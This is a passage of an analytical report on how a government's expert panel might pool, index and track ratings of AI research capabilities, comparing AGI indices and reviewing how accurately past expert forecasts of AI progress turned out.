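The median is unaffected by how extreme the most confident expert is, which protects it from careless or strategic answers. Murphy and colleagues note that a simple median performs well in many settings. The mean suits someone who thinks that one of the three experts has the correct probability but has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds gives near-certainty a lot of weight, because going from 80% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 25. This is reasonable if the expert knows something the others don't, but a single answer of 100% would make the pooled result 100% whatever the others said. Another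 advantage of this method is that if a new result doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, which is generally not true of the mean.

For a trigger, the median is usually the safest choice, because no single expert can move it far by exaggerating. But if experts divide 100% among three scenarios, the medians may not add up to 100%, so LEAP reports means for such questions. On a scale of described levels, an average of 2.4 has no clear meaning when the steps are unequal, but a median is still usable. With twenty answers ranked from lowest to highest, the tenth might be level 2 and the eleventh level 3, so the government should decide beforehand which of the two to use.

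The pooling method can also affect early warnings more than the central date. Zhang and colleagues combined their respondents' probability curves in two ways, and both results reached 50% in about the same year. But the curve made from the median respondent's parameters was steeper than the average of everyone's probabilities. A planner who wants to act when the chance reaches 10% would therefore get a different date from each method.

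### Disagreement that should stay visible

An average is most useful when experts differ through random error, because the errors partly cancel, but it can mislead when they differ for a reason. If eleven of the government's experts put AI at level 1 and nine put it at level 3, the median is level 1 and the trigger doesn't fire. The treasury would want to know that nearly half the panel thinks AI has already met the condition.

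LEAP measured how much of the uncertainty in its forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. On many questions it asked experts for a range as well as a central forecast, which let Murphy and colleagues split the total variation. About 49% came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and 51% from differences between experts. The split would be even if, for example, two experts forecast 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each expert's own variance would be 100, and the variance between their central forecasts would also be 100.

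A planner who sees only a typical expert's range, or only the spread of central forecasts, would therefore miss about half of the variation. The figures pool all of LEAP's questions of this kind, so the split for any one sub-problem could be very different, and the government should calculate its own.

Before averaging the ratings, the organisers should find out why the experts disagree. If some haven't seen the latest evidence, the others can show it to them. If the experts understood the question differently, the organisers should rewrite it and ask again. If the experts still fall into two camps after that, the organisers should report both, with the number of experts in each and their main reasons.

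Knowing the source of a disagreement can also redirect research. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Better ratings of AI progress would do little to settle that dispute. If the government's experts agree that AI chooses experiments at level 3 but disagree about whether this makes unaided research likely within two years, another round of ratings won't help. The government would learn more by asking them to redraw the map of sub-problems.

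## Combining the ratings into a record of readiness

After each round, the government has a median rating for every sub-problem and the spread of the panel's answers. It can show the ratings side by side, as a readiness profile, or merge them into a single index. An index is easier to follow over time, and a minister can remember it. But to merge the ratings, the government has to decide how far strength in one sub-problem makes up for weakness in another, and the right choice depends on what the planner wants to know.

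### One profile, four averages

Suppose the ratings on five sub-problems are 90, 90, 80, 60 and 10, where 100 is the level of a competent researcher. The table shows four ways to combine them, and how each result changes if AI gains ten points on its weakest sub-problem or on one of its strongest.

| Measure | Result | Weakest rises to 20 | A strongest rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66 | 68 | 68 |
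| Geometric mean | 52 | 60 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean | 33 | 49 | 33 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The arithmetic mean suits work made up of separate tasks, where AI's weakness at one kind of task doesn't affect how well it does the others. If each of the five ratings is the percentage of one kind of task that AI can do, and the five kinds are equally common, then the mean, 66%, is the percentage of all the tasks that AI can do.

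The geometric mean suits a chain of steps that must all succeed. If the ratings are the chances of success at each step, the whole chain succeeds 3.9% of the time, because the chances multiply. A system with a 52% chance at every step would do equally well.

The harmonic mean is the right average for speeds. Suppose a project has five stages that each take a person a week, and AI works on them at 90, 90, 80, 60 and 10% of human speed. The AI needs about fifteen weeks instead of five, so its overall speed is 33% of human speed, which is the harmonic mean of the five figures. It spends ten of those weeks on the slowest stage.

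The minimum shows whether AI has reached a given standard on all five abilities, which is what a planner needs to know if unaided research requires every one of them and none can be replaced. Where one ability can replace another, as cheap experiments replaced record-keeping in the earlier example, the planner should take the higher of the two ratings before finding the minimum.

A researcher can also take over the weakest stage of the project, in which case the job takes about six weeks instead of fifteen. An AI system with this profile is therefore a poor researcher on its own but a useful assistant, and no single index can be right for both uses. For a government worried about both, the profile is the better record, because the government can calculate an index from it whenever it has a specific question.

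When ratings are levels defined by descriptions, none of the three means is valid, because the steps between levels are unequal. Even taking the lowest rating makes sense only if level 3, say, is about equally demanding on every scale, which is not true of the OECD's scales.

### Is GPT-5 at 57% or 24%?

The best-known index of this kind comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its index scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test results vary together.

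| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means learning and retaining new information, such as a user's address or the plot of a film watched last weekend. Both models scored zero on it. Because the total is an arithmetic mean, a model that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would still get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that such a model would have a kind of amnesia and that the total "could be misleading". They recommended publishing the profile alongside the total.

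Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wanted the index itself to penalise imbalance. He used a family of averages that contains all four in the first table:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, as a fraction of full marks. $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ goes to zero, and the minimum as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Fourati rejected the minimum as a measure of progress because it doesn't rise until the weakest ability improves. He instead averaged $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This average was 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

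Fourati has a good argument that the abilities depend on one another, but his 24% is sensitive to how he handled zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaced zeros with one millionth. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean rises from about 15% to 39%, and the combined measure from 24% to about 36%. The graders awarded whole points out of ten, so they couldn't have distinguished a millionth from 1%.

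Fourati also pointed out that 24% was closer than the simple average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%. This is weak support for his measure, because the puzzles don't test long-term memory. While memory storage is at zero, his measure can't go above about 38%, however well a system reasons.

His best illustration is a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. The simple average rises by only three points, while the geometric mean rises from about 15% to 54%. The geometric mean is more useful for deciding where to look for the next large change, if memory really is holding the other abilities back.

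Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) was still using GPT-5's scores. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked Astra against many proposed tests of general intelligence and found no direct results for several of the dimensions. An index that goes a year without an update is of little use as a warning, even if its method is sound.

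### Which gaps needed a breakthrough?

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Hendrycks's co-author Adam Khoja and Hiscott sorted the missing abilities into three categories by how hard they would be to supply. "Business-as-usual" work is ordinary research and engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind modern language models. They thought memory storage needed a standard breakthrough, ordinary work would close the other gaps, and none was likely to need a paradigm shift.

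They expected reasoning to improve because the remaining difficulty seemed to lie in perception. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. The prediction looks right so far. In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

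Working memory for text was already at human level in 2025, and Khoja and Hiscott expected memory for images and sounds to follow. The evidence for images is encouraging but comes from a single test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48 on a spatial memory test and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.96.

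Invented facts have been harder to eliminate. Khoja and Hiscott called the problem tractable because Anthropic's models invented far fewer answers than GPT-5, which did so on more than 30% of the questions in one test. But VentureBeat reported that in a later test of 6,000 questions, the most accurate models were not always the most trustworthy. For vision, Khoja and Hiscott relied on a spatial test where people scored 88.9% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for a model 15 months older. Models were still near chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Without new scores on the same tests, it is hard to say whether ordinary work has closed the gaps in vision, hearing and speed.

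Memory storage was still a problem in late 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper comparing AI with human memory, argues that developers still have to build explicit memory into language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists continual learning among the areas where people still have an advantage. In September, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* said that Astra's ability to teach itself lasts for one session. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser also named the inability to learn as a limit of current models.

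So Khoja and Hiscott seem to have picked the right bottleneck, and at least two of their predictions about ordinary progress have held up. Their categories are hard to check more closely, because outsiders can see that a gap has closed but usually can't see how. If OpenAI had needed a breakthrough to improve Astra's reasoning and kept it secret, the scores would look the same.

The importance of the bottleneck is less clear. *A Definition of AGI* describes "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one, for example by rereading a very long record instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this would fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They may be right about research that AI does without human help. But by METR's estimate, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, while memory storage was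 still unsolved. A government that waited for the lowest rating to rise before training any inspectors would have missed this speed-up.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework with no overall score. Eight of the ten abilities it covers are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine these building blocks.

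Evaluators first test the AI system on a wide range of tasks for each ability, using questions that developers have not seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty that accounts for poor tasks, tasks that measure the wrong thing, and variation in the system's performance from one attempt to the next.

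Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any ability would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample. The second standard is strict, because most people are below the median on at least one ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it must be well under half.

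The framework was a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the areas where the available tests had the largest gaps.

### Where judgement enters

Both schemes are based on tests, whereas the government's ratings come from a panel. The schemes are therefore easier to repeat, but people still had to choose the abilities, the weights and the pass marks.

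The theory behind *A Definition of AGI* does not settle which abilities to include. One standard list in that tradition has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a chatbot without a body could get at most half marks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that psychologists validated their tests on people, so it is unclear whether the same questions measure the same ability in a machine.

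Equal weights are a choice as well, and Hendrycks and colleagues said other weights could be reasonable. Sometimes the choice matters little. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* drops some abilities, reweights the rest and gets about 54% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. But if memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get 44%.

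Setting a pass mark includes choosing which people to compare AI with. This matters because a system could easily draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. DeepMind's new framework uses the general adult population above a certain level of schooling. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains that DeepMind's earlier levels used people skilled at the task, with thresholds at the 50th and 90th percentiles.

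The threshold for an index can also change how much imbalance it allows. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a model with a zero on any ability can total at most 90%. At a 95% threshold, even the arithmetic mean therefore excludes a system with no long-term memory.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the system. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard software let Astra carry forward the notes it chose to keep, while an alternative preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long exchanges. At the same "high" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard software and 99.9% with the alternative. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they note that internet search would turn a test of historical memory into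 a test of searching. For the inspectors' trigger, the whole system is the right choice, because a developer automating research would use the best software it had. The panel should still record which software was used in the test.

These choices are a reason to keep the profile even if the government also publishes an index, because readers who prefer other weights can apply their own to the profile. Information Age quoted the computer scientist Toby Walsh as saying that the "general" in artificial general intelligence probably means there will never be a single test for it.

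### Keeping the record up to date

If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold between two six-monthly rounds. In the worst case, AI reaches the trigger level the day after a round and the panel doesn't record it for another six months. That delay is added to the two years and sixty days the government needs to pay for the training and complete it. Rating everything monthly would exhaust the panel. It would be less work to rate the sub-problems within one level of the trigger every three months, and the rest once a year. The organisers should also call an extra round when a major model appears or when someone finds a way round a sub-problem.

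Old ratings have to remain comparable with new ones, and benchmark records show how easily this fails. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) assembled a table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks but could fill only 42% of it, because older models had not been tested on the newer benchmarks, nor newer models on the older ones. An index can still place models on one scale if enough of them share some tests. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-4 at 126 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162, with a range around each figure. Fable 5's range is about 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro's is 159 to 165, so which of these two ranks higher means little.

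A panel can link ratings made under an old and a new description by using both in one round. Suppose the government decides that "the supervisor would accept most of its proposals" is too lenient for level 3, and adds that the proposals must be for projects lasting at least a month. The panel then rates the same systems under both wordings in the same session. If AI gets level 3 under the old wording and level 2 under the new, the record shows both ratings, so readers won't mistake the stricter wording for a decline in AI. The organisers should keep using the old wording for at least one more round. They should also save examples of each system's work, because a developer may withdraw a model before the panel rates it again.

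Every change needs a reason beside it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that five of the metrics published for Astra changed after its launch. A reader who saw only the final figures could not tell a correction from an improvement. The inspectors' record might contain entries like these:

| Change in rating | Reason | Did AI improve? |
|---|---|---|
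| Choosing experiments, 1 to 2 | A new model proposed some usable experiments in a trial | Yes |
| Judging results, 2 to 3 | Better software let an existing model check its earlier work | The system did, the model did not |
| Choosing experiments, 2 to 1 | Stricter wording; still 2 under the old wording | No |
| Writing code, 3 to 2 | Two stricter experts replaced two who left; the median of those who stayed is still 3 | Probably not |

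*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise says that nobody should narrow a list of abilities without declaring the change. Experts should also declare when they add an ability. Some entries will record news that changes no rating. For example, if the panel learns that cheap experiments can replace record-keeping, the ratings of both sub-problems may stay the same, but anyone relying on record-keeping as a warning needs to know the same day.

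## How accurate expert judgements of AI progress have been

The government now has a dated record of its panel's ratings and needs to know how far to trust them. There is little direct evidence on how accurate ratings of sub-problems are. The evidence on forecasts is better, because anyone can score them once the date arrives. Some forecasts also show whether experts knew what AI could already do, which they need to know to rate progress.

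### Forecasts of test scores

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

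| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI's scores on different tests tend to rise together, so it is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise. If they had been independent, the specialists' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' figures would put it at about 1 in 32,000.

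Specialists forecast more accurately than superforecasters on the AI questions, but not across all the questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The government should therefore plot trends on the relevant benchmarks beside its panel's ratings, and ask the panel to explain any large departure from those trends.

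The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found the same bias in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and a group of professional superforecasters was furthest off. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

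Forecasts for 2025 came closer. Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 people, most early in their careers. The AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The last column of the table shows the expected gain divided by the actual gain, so a figure below 1 means they underestimated the gain.

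| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.3 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

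These respondents forecast only one year ahead, whereas the tournament's participants forecast up to three. They had also chosen to answer a survey about rapid AI progress, so they were presumably more optimistic than a typical researcher. But respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The organisers raised some of the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3, so not everyone started from the figures in the table.

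### The same 32 tasks, asked twice

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers that included the fraction question also covered 32 concrete tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-seller. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could within a year build a system to do it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* noted that the forecast dates for many of the tasks would arrive within a decade and so provide a test of the experts' accuracy.

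Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, carried out such a test in February 2023. It judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, when the experts had expected about nine. It then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if AI had done the task and 0 if it had not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts' median forecasts scored 0.21. When Rethink Priorities shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. The group took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest, although text and code had progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

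The evidence for this skill is weak. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. The shuffled score of 0.31 came from a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. By then, AI had done four of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. That is twice the rate, but with so few tasks the difference could be luck.

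In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the same survey and also found no overall bias, with six tasks arriving earlier than the median date and six later. He then scored a summer 2022 repeat of the survey, which used the same wording but mostly different researchers. He counted nine tasks that AI had done, all sooner than the new median dates. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. The correlation between the order the experts predicted for the tasks and the order in which AI did them was only 0.1 to 0.2.

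Alexander counted two further tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as done when he scored the first survey but not when he scored the second. Including them would make the 2022 respondents' forecasts look even less accurate, since they had predicted 2027 for both.

He suggested that many respondents answer according to how hard a task sounds, so a moderately hard problem seems five or ten years away whenever someone asks. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents always placed it the same number of years away. This habit happened to produce good forecasts in 2016 but not in 2022. A panel with the same habit would keep giving a sub-problem similar ratings even as AI solved it.

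The 2016 respondents were also badly wrong about proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, which they placed last of the 32 tasks. Their median date was 2066 and the 2022 respondents' was 2037, but AI has already proved such theorems.

### Experts who were out of date

For consistency, the 2022 survey kept several tasks that AI had already done, and respondents wrongly thought some of them were still beyond it. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading players in 2019. They expected AI to write simple sorting code in Python four years later than it actually did.

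Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task unless it was still unsolved. Alexander tested this explanation with five other tasks, which ChatGPT first did about three months after the survey closed. The experts' median forecasts for these were between four and ten years, so a misleading question can't be the whole explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which involves working out why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. Most participants said after 2030, but by April 2025, tests by the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3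 already matched the best team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's overall score as 43.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

The participants had answered some months before that result, so their mistake differed slightly from the one about poker. But their forecast of more than five years proved wrong within months, and the error affected their advice. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By the experts' own reasoning, the lower figure was therefore five times too low after April 2025.

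The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if half of non-experts could use AI to make influenza virus. With two safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%: AI companies would protect their models against being tricked, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. So a late rating could delay measures that the experts considered effective.

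### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, is so new that most of its questions have not yet resolved, but some of its forecasts can already be compared with events. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had made 84% of the expected gain with more than seven months of the year left, although measurements of such long horizons have wide margins of error.

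The panel's longer forecast is harder to understand. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not compare their two answers.

At the end of 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

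The experts clearly expected too little progress, but the test was too small to tell how many years late their forecasts were. A reader commented beneath the report that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 therefore differed by about three problems, which is why the result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks.

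Superforecasters expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes LEAP's early-2026 median forecasts for when AI would beat the superforecasters' results on that benchmark: 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched those results. Although AI still had to beat them, even the 2028 forecast now looks late.

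### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Only one had been solved by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Estimates for 2040 varied widely, with a tenth of the experts giving at least 95% and another tenth no more than 10%.

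Optimists argued that computers can check mathematical proofs, and that AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Doubters replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career and needs new concepts. Several thought that AI would first need a different architecture.

A year later, it was clear that the doubters were wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous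 problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found every step valid.

A few months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had tried to settle the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that it did improve a related result, raising the share of a certain set of numbers known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. A panel that met after this attempt would have been right to rate the problem unsolved, but its rating would have been out of date before its next six-monthly round.

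LEAP's question is still formally open, though. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

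Both solutions date from 2026, so the two-year wait before a prize can be awarded means the answer for 2027 will be no. People who gave low probabilities will score well even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 forecasts also depend on how the prize is administered as well as on the mathematics, and the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared. The 2040 forecasts are the best guide to what the experts thought of AI, because a two-year wait matters little over fifteen years. A 60% chance by 2040 was not a bad forecast, but few of the people who gave it can have expected AI to solve a problem within fifteen months.

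### Physical tasks and effects on society

Forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions from 77 people, whose median answers appear below.

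| | Completed all three with internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists expected | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters expected | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 expected | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages in the last row correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial couldn't have detected a small benefit from AI. But the forecasters had expected success to more than double, and nothing like that happened. The virologists had the highest median forecasts, though the groups of forecasters were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance.

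The virology test and the trial together show how an expert could overrate AI. By 2025 a model could diagnose a failed experiment on paper better than most virologists, but access to such models did not measurably help novices do the experiments. The 2016 survey's robotics forecasts were also too optimistic. These are only two cases, and the trial tested only models available in summer 2025.

The trial's forecasters also put the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.3%. Experts in the earlier study had said their estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, and o3 had already done so when the trial's forecasters answered. The comparison is rough because the people were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. It still suggests that experts may revise their views less than they predict when a hypothetical condition comes true.

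Forecasts of social effects have been both too low and too high. The 421 people in Epoch AI's analysis expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Both errors were proportionally larger than any of their errors on benchmarks. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, as revenue was already nearer $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Epoch AI thought forecasters also had less good data to extrapolate from for social effects.

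This survey therefore does not support the idea that experts misjudge benchmarks more than effects on society. Whether progress depends on physical work and outside approval seems to matter more. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected much cheaper clean hydrogen and much more carbon capture by 2024 than the world had, and both technologies require building plants. AI revenue, by contrast, can grow as fast as customers sign up. Robotaxis will be another test. LEAP's median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2% because of regulation and the time it takes to expand from city to city.

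The hardest question for the inspectors is whether experts overrate or underrate AI at intellectual work that is difficult to score, such as choosing experiments. Few forecasts about such work have reached their target dates, and scorers can disagree about those that have. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high school history essay by 2023. Alexander counted this as a success that year, but Rethink Priorities looked at much the same evidence in February and found the essays too weak. The size of an expert's error depends on which scorer is right.

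### Correcting a rating for a known lag

Suppose the government compares its panel's record with trials by outside researchers and finds that the panel usually awards a new level six months after a trial first showed that AI had reached it. A December rating then describes what AI could do in June. If AI has been taking about 18 months to rise one level, the government should assume that it is already about a third of the way from the recorded level to the next, and expect it to get there six months sooner than the record implies.

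When experts estimate a quantity that grows at a steady rate, the correction is

$$x_{\text{now}} = x_{\text{rated}} \times 2^{L/d}$$

where $L$ is the lag and $d$ the doubling time. If the panel puts the time horizon at 10 hours, the lag is six months and the horizon doubles every four months, the corrected figure is about 28 hours. But if the lag is really two months, the true figure is 14 hours and the correction has doubled it. If the lag is ten months, the true figure is 57. A government that has seen lags between two and ten months should therefore use the whole range, 14 to 57 hours, and not just the figure in the middle.

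A correction that fits one subject can also make forecasts of another worse. In the forecasts for 2025, the gain on Cybench was 1.74 times what the median respondent expected. Multiplying every expected gain by 1.74 would have given a forecast of 68% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and an impossible 112% on SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, when Rethink Priorities shortened all the 2016 waiting times by a factor of 1.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.29. Lengthening them by the same factor worsened it to 0.26. Bringing forward only the dates for text and code would have helped, but someone in 2016 would have needed to know which areas to change.

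Experts also correct themselves. The machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment were better calibrated by the second year, so a correction based on their first-year errors would have made the second-year forecasts too high. People can also overcorrect. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts may prove right, but they rely heavily on one trial of models that are now more than a year old.

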